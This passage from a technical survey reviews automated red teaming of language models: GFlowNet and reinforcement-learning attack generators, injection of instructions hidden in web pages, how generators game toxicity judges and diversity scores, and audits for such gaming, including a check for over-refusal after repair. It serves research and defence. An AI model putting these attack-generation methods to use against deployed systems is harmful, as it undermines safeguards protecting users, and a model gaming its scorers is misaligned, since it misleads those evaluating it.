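In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) group similar prompts into "species" during the search instead of using fixed categories. By default, their program rewrites and combines prompts from a single species, but it can draw on several when the best score stops improving. They tested two measures of similarity, one that compared embeddings and one that used a language model to judge whether each prompt implied the other. They combined each measure with two grouping rules, one that groups prompts close to a leader and one that links neighbours into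 chains. They ran each of the four combinations ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run.

The choice of measure greatly changed the groups. With embeddings, each species mostly covered one topic, while the implication measure and the chaining rule together produced a few large species that mixed unrelated topics. Chaining can mix topics under any measure. For example, a question about returning a helmet resembles one about returning a bicycle, which resembles one about cycling home, so all three end up in the same species.

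In every combination, the best prompts became less diverse in meaning as the search went on, and more species didn't reliably prevent this. The differences in success were too uncertain to show which combination worked best. Removing the fixed grid lets a search form groups that nobody planned, but the designer again relies on a similarity measure.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generator that maximises its average reward should write only its best output. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, have a different aim, which is to write each output with a probability proportional to its reward:

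probability of x = R(x)/Z,

where R(x) is the reward and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible outputs. If A, B and C were the only possible outputs and quality were the reward, they would get these shares:

| Output | Reward | Share | Share if rewards are raised to the tenth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 46% | 85% |
| B | 0.80 | 39% | 15% |
| C | 0.30 | 15% | almost 0% |

The power sets the balance between quality and variety, much as a weight does. At the hundredth power, the generator would write A about 29 million times as often as B, which is effectively collapse.

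With only three outputs, a low reward for gibberish is enough to keep it rare. Real generators can produce far more gibberish. In the earlier calculation for ten-token prompts, only about 10^13 of the 10^47 possible strings were plausible. Suppose every plausible string has a reward of 1 and every other string has a reward of 0.2. Even with rewards raised to the tenth power, the implausible strings together have about 10^27 times as much probability as the plausible ones.

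The reward therefore needs a language-model prior, a factor that is small for text to which a language model assigns low probability. If the model assigns each implausible token a probability of one in a million, all the strings made up entirely of such tokens have a combined prior probability of about 10^−13.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, use the reward

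R(x) = toxicity^s × (reference probability)^r,

where toxicity is the classifier's probability averaged over several replies, and the designer chooses the powers s and r. With r = 1, this is the same distribution that ordinary training with a KL penalty would aim for if its quality score were the logarithm of toxicity. The advantage of a GFlowNet must therefore come mostly from how it trains.

For each prompt x, training reduces the error

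(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²,

where π(x) is the generator's probability of writing x and the program learns an estimate of Z. The error is zero for every prompt only when the probabilities are proportional to the rewards. The program can calculate it for any prompt, including one from much earlier in the run, so the generator can keep learning from a rare success. Half of the training prompts, on average, come from such a store.

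The powers were hard to set. Depending on s, the generator lost much of its diversity or much of its success. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected the first-stage prompts that passed thresholds for toxicity and fluency, then trained the original model to imitate them, weighting every prompt equally. As a result, the final generator no longer samples in proportion to reward.

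### Did the GFlowNet find more?

Lee and colleagues tested the method on several targets. The results for Gemma-2b-it, a small safety-trained chat model, show what each stage contributed.

| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained generator shown five known attacks | 18.3% |
| Reinforcement learning for success alone | 98.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% |
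| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only success had the highest success rate, but its prompts were nearly identical, and none of them worked on nine of ten other models. Between 23% and 77% of the prompts from the two-stage method worked on those models. The first stage alone did worse than showing an untrained generator a few examples, so it was mainly useful for collecting material for the second stage.

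*DiveR-CT* objects that sampling in proportion to reward doesn't help a generator reach its first successes, because the generator has to find a good region before it can make that region more probable. The first stage's weak results on resistant targets fit this objection. However, against Llama-2-7b-chat the first stage collected 9,021 prompts that passed the thresholds, while a run with novelty rewards collected none. The novelty run may have used a poor weight for that target, since the default weights of curiosity-driven red teaming also failed on resistant models in *DiveR-CT*'s tests.

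Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, argue that the estimate of Z makes training unstable. They remove it by comparing prompts in pairs. For two prompts x and y, their training reduces

(log[π(x)/π(y)] − log[R(x)/R(y)])².

Z is the same for both prompts, so it cancels. The method also ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because the difference may be noise.

Kwon and colleagues measured variety by grouping the successful prompts by the similarity of their embeddings and counting the groups. None of the GFlowNets had a diversity score in its reward, so their training had not optimised this count. The table gives averages over three runs of 1,024 prompts each, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the target.

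| Method | Attack success rate | Distinct successful groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with curiosity rewards | 36.8% | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

Much of the gain over the earlier GFlowNet came from a better fluency check. With toxicity alone as the reward, training with either the old or the new objective ended up producing gibberish and no successful attacks. Multiplying the reward by the reference probability gave 14 groups with the old objective and 20 with the new one. A stricter check raised these counts to 67 and 108, and ignoring noisy pairs raised the new objective's count to 121.

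The stricter check sets the reward to zero if the average log-probability of a prompt's least likely tokens is too low. Ordinary perplexity, by contrast, averages over the whole text. The designer still has to choose the threshold and how many tokens to average, and a prompt with several unusual names could fail.

Kwon and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of the target on each method's prompts. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded 83% of the time against the copy trained on Rainbow Teaming's prompts, but only 23% against the copy trained on the earlier GFlowNet's prompts. This is further evidence that fixed categories can leave large gaps. The copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's own prompts resisted nearly all attacks, including new prompts from the same generator.

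A GFlowNet's remaining weakness is that it spreads probability over strings, while a red team wants to cover faults. Suppose one fault has a thousand different wordings, each with a reward of 0.8, and another has a single wording with a reward of 0.95. If the prior gives every wording equal weight, the first fault gets 99.9% of the probability. Sampling in proportion to reward keeps a fault from disappearing when another scores slightly higher, but it still gives more probability to faults with many wordings.

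### Choosing the goals first

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) divide the work into two steps. A language model first writes a long list of varied goals, each with its own test of success. The researchers then train a generator to achieve whichever goal it receives. For the bicycle shop's assistant, one goal might be to make it state a wrong return period and another to make it recommend a rival shop. The goals don't have to work as attacks, so the researchers can concentrate on variety in the first step.

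For each goal, the generator also receives a simple example attack. Its reward multiplies up to four scores:

- whether the attack succeeded
- how closely the first attempt resembles the example
- how much each later attempt differs from the most similar earlier one
- whether the prompt is short enough.

The length score discourages the generator from adding arbitrary text to appear more diverse. One version of the method also removes the part of each embedding that depends on the goal before comparing attempts. Changing the topic then adds little to the diversity reward, so the generator has to vary its tactics.

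Beutel and colleagues tested this on two tasks with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. In the first, the generator wrote instructions to be hidden in material that the target reads, such as a web page, and success was measured only by the goal's own test. The untrained generator succeeded 2% of the time, and the trained versions succeeded 32% to 42% of the time. Overall diversity fell only slightly, from 0.23 for the untrained generator to 0.20 to 0.21 for the trained versions.

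The generator's second task was to elicit unsafe replies, and the success score was the average of the goal's test and a general moderation score. The table gives averages over three training runs and ten attempts per goal. The success rate is based on the moderation score, and the last column shows how often a reply also passed the goal's own test.

| Training | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of tactics | Goal achieved |
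|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 1% |
| Goals, trained on single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 | 15% |
| Goals, trained on several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 | 3% |
| Goals, several attempts, tactics rewarded | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 | 3% |

The generators trained with goals were more diverse, but they mostly ignored the goals. Averaging the two success scores made this possible, because a reply with a moderation score of 0.9 that misses the goal completely still scores 0.45. Multiplying the scores would have given that reply zero, but it would also have made early successes rarer. In a separate test, resemblance to the example attacks contributed more to diversity than the goals' own tests did.

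The results also vary a lot between runs, especially for curiosity rewards, whose success rate has an error of 42 percentage points. Beutel and colleagues add that the curiosity-driven prompts looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their diversity scores. A designer who uses separate goals should therefore measure how often the generator achieves them, because varied goals don't help if the generator has learned to ignore them.

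### Withholding reward and training two generators

*Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025) proposes two simpler changes to reinforcement learning and reports that they improve both success and diversity over existing baselines. The first, Defender, gives no reward for a prompt that the search has already found, so the generator has to keep searching for new ones. This imitates a developer who fixes each fault as it is found.

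Unlike average novelty, this rule doesn't weaken as the history grows. Once the search has found A, repeating A gets no reward, however many other prompts are on record. Deciding what counts as the same prompt is difficult. If only exact copies count, changing a comma restores the full reward. If similar prompts count too, the designer needs a similarity measure and a cut-off, and the generator can learn to make prompts that differ just enough to pass the cut-off. The search can also run out of good prompts. Once A and B no longer get a reward, C has the highest remaining reward, at 0.30, so the designer still needs a minimum standard for quality.

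The second technique, Teamplay, trains two generators together and adds the KL divergence between them to the reward, so each is rewarded for writing what the other wouldn't. This discourages them from producing the same prompts but doesn't require variety within either one. If each generator writes a single prompt that the other would write once in a million tries, the divergence is about 13.8, far more than the highest quality score of 1. The pair would earn a large bonus while producing only two prompts between them. They could also raise the divergence by opening the same questions with different filler words. A small weight or a cap would limit the bonus, but the designer would still need to check each generator's output for repetition.

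## Checking whether a run has over-optimised

The quality and diversity scores used in training will usually look good at the end of a run, because training optimises them, so the designer needs other evidence. If quality fell as variety rose, the cause may be a real trade-off, a diversity score that the generator gamed, or a quality score that it gamed. A gamed quality score may not fall at all, so a run with good scores needs the same checks as a disappointing one.

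The audit below starts with quick automatic checks and leaves those that take more work until fewer outputs remain. It is written for a red-teaming run, where a success is a prompt that draws a toxic reply. For other generators, a success is an output that meets the quality standard.

| Step | What to do | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove unreadable outputs and record how many there were | Gamed diversity score |
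| 2 | Score the rest with a held-out judge | Gamed quality score |
| 3 | Measure diversity only among successes, using equally large samples from each run | Gamed diversity score |
| 4 | Repeat this with a diversity measure that was not in the reward | Gamed diversity score |
| 5 | Compare methods at the same success rate | Genuine trade-off |
| 6 | Plot all these results over the course of training | All three, and when each began |
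| 7 | Have people read a random sample | Either score gamed, including mistakes that both judges share |
| 8 | Use the successes to repair the target, then attack it again | Either score gamed, without showing which |

Comparing methods at equal success rates helps because a method can look more diverse just by producing more failures. If its advantage disappears in that comparison, the method has only traded quality for variety.

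If the test is meant to cover attackers, the designer should audit the unreadable prompts separately instead of discarding them.

### A worked comparison

In this invented example, two runs each produce 1,000 prompts. Each row counts only the prompts that passed the row above.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the training judge | 900 | 700 |
| Also pass a held-out judge | 600 | 650 |
| Also readable | 450 | 620 |
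| Kinds of fault among those left | 60 | 90 |

Run 1 looks better on the training judge's scores, but run 2 has more usable prompts and exposes more faults. The held-out judge rejects a third of run 1's apparent successes, and the readability check removes a quarter of the rest. For run 2, the figures are 7% and 5%. The readability check comes last in the table to show each loss separately. Running it first would leave the same prompts and give the held-out judge fewer to score.

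Some outputs that pass the training judge will normally fail the held-out judge, because any two judges disagree on borderline cases and selecting outputs that pass one judge also selects some of its mistakes. The untrained generator provides a baseline. If 90% of its apparent successes also pass the held-out judge, run 2's 93% is unremarkable, while run 1's 67% suggests that training has exploited the training judge's mistakes.

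Run 2 also has more prompts left, which gives it more chances to include a rare fault. To compare the runs fairly, the designer can draw 450 of run 2's 620 prompts at random. Each prompt has a 73% chance of being drawn, and each of the 90 kinds of fault has at least one prompt, so the sample should contain at least 65 kinds on average. Run 2 therefore stays ahead however unevenly its prompts are spread over the faults.

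The table leaves out the prompts that failed the training judge, 100 in run 1 and 300 in run 2. Some may be real successes that the training judge missed, so the designer should run the held-out judge on all readable prompts.

Run 2 is better on both measures, so there is no trade-off between them. If Run 2 had exposed 90 kinds of fault with only 300 usable prompts, the designer would need to adjust one method until both had the same success rate before deciding which was better.

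### DiveR-CT's test with a second classifier

In *DiveR-CT*, the researchers took every prompt generated during training and scored the target's replies with both the training classifier and a second classifier held out from training.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only success, had a much lower success rate on the second classifier than on the first. For the other methods, the drop was large when the training success rate was high and smaller at the middle level. At the lowest training success rate, their success rate was higher on the second classifier than on the first. At each level, the method with a quality floor had a higher success rate on the second classifier than the curiosity-driven method with fixed weights.

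This pattern fits the paper's explanation that optimising the toxicity score less strongly leads to less over-optimisation. It also suggests that the diversity comparisons were fair to the fixed-weight method, since the researchers had matched the methods' success rates on the training classifier, and the floor method succeeded more often on the second classifier.

However, the paper is inconsistent about which classifier the researchers used. The main text and the chart's caption name da-electra-hatespeech-detection, a model for detecting hate speech in Danish. An appendix names roberta-hate-speech-dynabench-r4-target, an English model that Hong and colleagues had used in most of their experiments. The English model is more plausible because the replies were in English, but the paper doesn't confirm this. If the researchers used the Danish model, we can learn little about over-optimisation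 from the test, since the two classifiers could disagree just because one was built for Danish.

Even with the English model, the test gives only one measurement of the gap. Over-optimisation means the gap grows with training, but two classifiers with different standards would disagree from the first batch. The paper combines all the prompts from a run, so its results don't show whether the gap grew.

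The result for ordinary reinforcement learning also comes from very few distinct prompts. In the published samples, the generator's prompts repeatedly request definitions of the same anatomical word, and many of the replies are muddled anatomy rather than insults. The training classifier scored some of these replies as high as 99%. If the second classifier gives that one kind of reply low scores, the whole run's success rate falls. The run still failed, since it found little else, but the drop is a poor estimate of how often the training classifier is wrong in general.

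### The 196 prompts against Llama 2

The best-known result of curiosity-driven red teaming may be an example of a gamed quality score. Hong and colleagues reported 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model trained with human feedback to avoid such replies. They took this as evidence that training with human feedback was not enough to make language models safe.

The published replies don't support that conclusion well. The four in the main table are the polite corrections described earlier. About ten more in an appendix, with toxicity scores up to 99%, follow the same pattern. One says a cat and a dog cannot live in the same house, and another says a dog cannot have a litter. Only one of the four in the main table could reasonably count as demeaning, because it says a Chinese cook has no personal life or experiences.

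The chatbot's system prompt, the instructions for how it should behave, helps explain these replies. If a question made no sense, the chatbot was supposed to explain why instead of answering. The generator seems to have found questions that made the chatbot do this when it shouldn't have.

It is less clear why the classifier scored the corrections as toxic. One possible reason is that its developers trained it to recognise subtle hate speech, which often claims a group of people is incapable of something. Many of the corrections say children, cats or dogs are "not capable" of something. A classifier that had learned to react to such wording would score them as toxic, but Hong and colleagues did not test whether this one had.

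This judgement comes from reading the published samples, not from measuring an error rate. The researchers chose which examples to print, and the other replies may be worse. But a very small error rate could account for the whole result. The experiment kept the setup of earlier tests that produced 40,000 prompts each, so the 196 reported successes would be about 0.5% of the total. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200 would produce about as many even if the chatbot never wrote anything toxic. Training would make this worse by steering the generator towards prompts whose replies the classifier got wrong.

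Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to provoke the same chatbot for five minutes each. None of their 100 prompts drew a reply that scored above 50%. The researchers concluded that automatic red teaming can find prompts that people overlook, but 100 prompts are too few to show this. Even if people succeeded as often as the generator, at 196 in 40,000, they would have about a 61% chance of finding nothing in 100 attempts. The people also had no reward leading them towards the classifier's mistakes.

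The prompts did reveal a fault, since a chatbot that denies obvious facts is unhelpful. But a developer who believed the label would try to fix the fault by teaching the chatbot to refuse these questions, when it should answer them.

*DiveR-CT* includes even clearer classifier errors. When its quality-only generator prompted Llama-2-7b-chat to define a vulgar word, the classifier gave the chatbot's refusal a toxicity score of 79%. Refusals by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to supply pictures scored between 64% and 83%. All of these refusals count as successful attacks at the paper's 50% threshold. The reported success rates against these two models may therefore be too high, although a few examples can't show by how much.

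### What the original check found

Hong and colleagues checked whether the generator was exploiting its classifier, using Dolly-v2-7B, a less resistant target. The classifier's scores for Dolly's replies correlated with those of two other classifiers at 0.95 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect. This is reassuring only if the classifiers make different mistakes, because classifiers that all react to the same words will agree even when they are all wrong.

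The researchers also had GPT-4 label 3,000 replies from each red-teaming method as toxic or not. The table compares GPT-4's labels with the training classifier's.

| | Classifier: not toxic | Classifier: toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: not toxic | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4: toxic | 3.6% | 23.6% |

The classifier flagged 44.5% of the replies, and GPT-4 agreed with 53% of those flags. That agreement rate is low, especially since GPT-4's instructions defined toxicity as including anything that could make someone uncomfortable.

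The paper reports a precision of 0.71, which should be the share of the classifier's toxic flags that GPT-4 confirmed. The table gives this number only if you treat "not toxic" as the class to be detected and swap the labels for GPT-4 and the classifier. If the printed labels are the wrong way round, GPT-4 confirmed 87% of the toxic flags instead of 53%. Anyone relying on this check would need the original data to know which figure is right.

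Neither figure would necessarily apply to Llama 2, because a judge's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) depends on how common toxic replies are. Suppose a judge flags 90% of toxic replies and 1% of harmless ones. If half of all replies are toxic, 99% of its flags are correct, but if one reply in a thousand is toxic, only 8% are correct. A judge that is good enough for a weak target can therefore be nearly useless for a resistant one, which gives fewer toxic replies.

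### How reliable newer judges are

Many developers now use a large language model as the judge instead of a small classifier. Such a judge can follow a written definition of harm and take the prompt into account, but it still makes mistakes. Recent work suggests that these mistakes are most likely in the conditions that red teaming creates.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels on several models' replies to several kinds of attack, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Across the attacks, the judges were poor at telling harmful replies from harmless ones, even though judges can do well in the usual validation tests. The paper examines three changes that could make judges less reliable, including changes of attack and of model. Attacks can produce distorted text unlike the text used to validate the judge, and a judge validated on one model's replies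 becomes less accurate on another's. Individual judges' scores were also not consistently related to how harmful people found a reply.

Judges can also miss harm because of how a reply is written. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes such as a different writing style could increase a judge's miss rate on harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. When they altered replies to deceive the judges, some judges classified every harmful reply as safe. A low success rate on a held-out judge could therefore mean that the generator found few real faults, or that the judge missed them.

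The judge's accuracy also depends on the topic. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), language models are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than at finding safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance. A generator rewarded for new topics may therefore move from subjects the judge handles well to ones it handles badly. The designer should check the judge separately on each topic, since good accuracy on the common ones can hide poor accuracy on the rest.

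Some judges agree closely with people. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person labelled 185 replies in English, Chinese and a mixture of languages without seeing the judge's labels. The person and the judge agreed on which replies were unsafe with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. A simpler detector that searched for fixed phrases missed most of the unsafe replies.

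That result comes from one annotator and from replies that weren't produced by a generator trained against the judge, so it doesn't contradict the more pessimistic findings. But it shows that a useful check can be small. A designer can realistically label a couple of hundred replies from each run, and those labels are better evidence than a judge's published accuracy.

A held-out judge should also differ from the training judge, for example in its base model and training data. Two classifiers that learned from similar examples of hate speech may well make the same mistakes, so passing the second adds little evidence.

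### Zheng and colleagues' measure of toxicity and diversity

The diversity results need similar checks. Zheng and colleagues make three criticisms of how earlier red-teaming papers measured their runs:

- they reused the novelty rewards recorded during training, which become outdated as the history grows
- they did not remove gibberish before reporting toxicity and diversity
- they had no single score that combined the two.

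The first problem is real, because a prompt that was new when the generator wrote it keeps its high recorded novelty even if the generator later copies it repeatedly. But it doesn't apply to the main results of curiosity-driven red teaming. Hong and colleagues calculated diversity afterwards, averaging over 100 random samples of 100 successful prompts each. This also gives every method the same sample size, as the audit requires. The criticism about gibberish is fairer, since penalising gibberish during training doesn't guarantee that none remains in the results.

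Zheng and colleagues calculate a prompt's diversity at the end of the run as roughly

log(distance to its k-th nearest neighbour),

where the distance is between embeddings. A prompt in a crowded area gets a low score and an isolated one gets a high score. Their composite score multiplies each prompt's toxicity by its diversity and adds up the results, leaving out prompts that are below a toxicity threshold or above a gibberish limit.

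They compared five methods on the film-review and instruction-following tasks:

- quality-only reinforcement learning
- a reward for varied replies, based on Casper and colleagues' method
- curiosity-driven red teaming
- a version of DiveR-CT
- CALM, which rewards novelty after every token instead of once per prompt.

None of the five methods scored above 0.5 on the composite, and the researchers see significant room for improvement. They also found that the methods with a constraint, DiveR-CT and CALM, outperformed those without one.

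A score of 0.5 on this scale is hard to interpret. The printed formula sums over as many as 50,000 prompts per run, so the reported scores must have been averaged or rescaled. The logarithm is also negative for distances below 1. At a distance of 0.5, for example, the diversity score is −0.69, so a more toxic reply would lower the total. The code presumably corrects for this, but the paper doesn't give the highest possible score, so readers can't tell how far the methods fall short of it.

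The ranking also doesn't show that a quality floor helps. In this comparison, the constraint applied only to gibberish, and DiveR-CT maximised toxicity like the other methods. Unlike the curiosity-driven method, DiveR-CT also used nearest neighbours for its novelty reward, so the constraint may not explain its better result.

The composite checks readability, but a method can still game its toxicity and diversity scores. It reuses the toxicity scores recorded during training, so a reply that got an undeserved score from the training judge still counts in full. Its diversity score uses the same embedding model as the novelty rewards, so a method that had learned to exploit that model's mistakes would get credit for them again in the evaluation.

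Zheng and colleagues then built a sixth method that used their diversity score as its novelty reward. It beat the curiosity-driven method and DiveR-CT by a large margin on the film-review task but was only comparable to them on instruction following. A method trained on half of the composite should do well on the composite, so the film-review result may not reflect a better search. Comparing the methods on a diversity measure that none of them had trained on would have been a fairer test.

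Combining the scores also hides which one a designer needs to improve. A run with a toxicity of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.4 has the same product as one with a toxicity of 0.4 and a diversity of 0.9. Reporting the two scores separately avoids this.

### Plotting the run over time

Totals for a whole run can hide a late failure. If a generator explores well for 80,000 prompts and repeats itself for the last 20,000, its overall figures may still look good. The designer can divide the run into equal blocks of, say, 5,000 prompts and repeat the automatic checks on a random sample from each.

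The curves help separate the possible causes. If success keeps rising on the training judge but falls on the held-out judge, the generator is probably gaming the quality score. If the rewarded diversity score rises while an independent measure stays flat, the generator is probably gaming the diversity score. In a genuine trade-off between quality and diversity, success falls by a similar amount on both judges and diversity rises on both measures.

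The curves also show when to stop. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score rose to a peak and then fell, so it is usually best to keep the version of the generator saved nearest the held-out peak. A red team can keep the useful prompts from every block, but it gains little by continuing after the held-out success rate has collapsed.

A generator can write the same varied assortment in every block, so measuring diversity within blocks isn't enough. If it does this, a cumulative count of the kinds of fault found will level off. The count will also level off if the target has no more faults that the generator could find, so the designer may need to try a different search method to tell which is the cause.

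Output length can also be a warning sign. In *DiveR-CT*, prompts became shorter as training went on, and their average length levelled off near the end under quality-only training and in some curiosity-driven runs. The researchers suggest that the plateau reflects a generator stuck on a few prompts. Length is easy to record, but a steady average doesn't prove collapse, since varied prompts can have similar lengths.

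### Reading a random sample

People should read outputs chosen at random, because hand-picked examples can't show how common a problem is. The designer can mix outputs from the runs being compared and hide which run each came from and how the judges scored it. Raters should see the prompt and the reply, and answer separately whether the prompt is readable, whether the reply is harmful and what fault it reveals.

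A sample of 200 successes gives a reasonable estimate. If raters confirm 140 of them, the true share is probably within about 6 percentage points of 70%. In the invented comparison, suppose raters confirm 60% of a sample from run 1's 450 usable prompts and 90% of a sample from run 2's 620. Run 1 then has an estimated 270 real successes and run 2 has 558, a gap of 288 compared with 170 by the judges' count.

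A smaller sample of outputs that the held-out judge rejected is also worth reading. If any of them are harmful replies, the judge is missing faults, which a sample of successes can't show.

### Using the prompts to repair the target

The last test is whether the prompts help the developer fix the model. If most of the successes were classifier errors, training the model on them should do little to protect it from real attacks. If the prompts were minor variations that exploit the same fault, training on them should help with that fault but leave others unfixed.

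In the repair test from *DiveR-CT*, described earlier, prompts from the quality-floor method protected the target best. For each repair, the researchers paired every successful prompt with a random one of 50 refusals written by GPT-4 Turbo, and added twice as many ordinary instructions. They repeated this with prompts from three runs of each method.

This is good evidence because the attacks on the repaired models came from existing collections of red-teaming prompts, so none of the generators could have trained on them. The ratio of refusals to ordinary instructions was also fixed, so the methods differed in the prompts they supplied and not in how many the target saw.

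The researchers plausibly attribute the advantage to broader coverage, but better accuracy could also explain it, since the quality-floor method's prompts held up better on the second classifier. Quality-only training also differed from the other two methods in having a higher success rate on the training classifier. Human labels on the prompts used for the repair would help separate these explanations.

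The test also needs a check for excessive refusal, because a model that refused every request would resist every attack. The repaired models kept their scores on four general benchmarks, which test skills such as common-sense reasoning, but a model can do well on these and still refuse ordinary requests. The risk is greater when the classifier has mislabelled harmless replies as harmful, because the repair then trains the target model to refuse the harmless questions that prompted them. To test for this, a developer can give the model harmless requests that resemble the red-teaming prompts and count its refusals before and after the repair.
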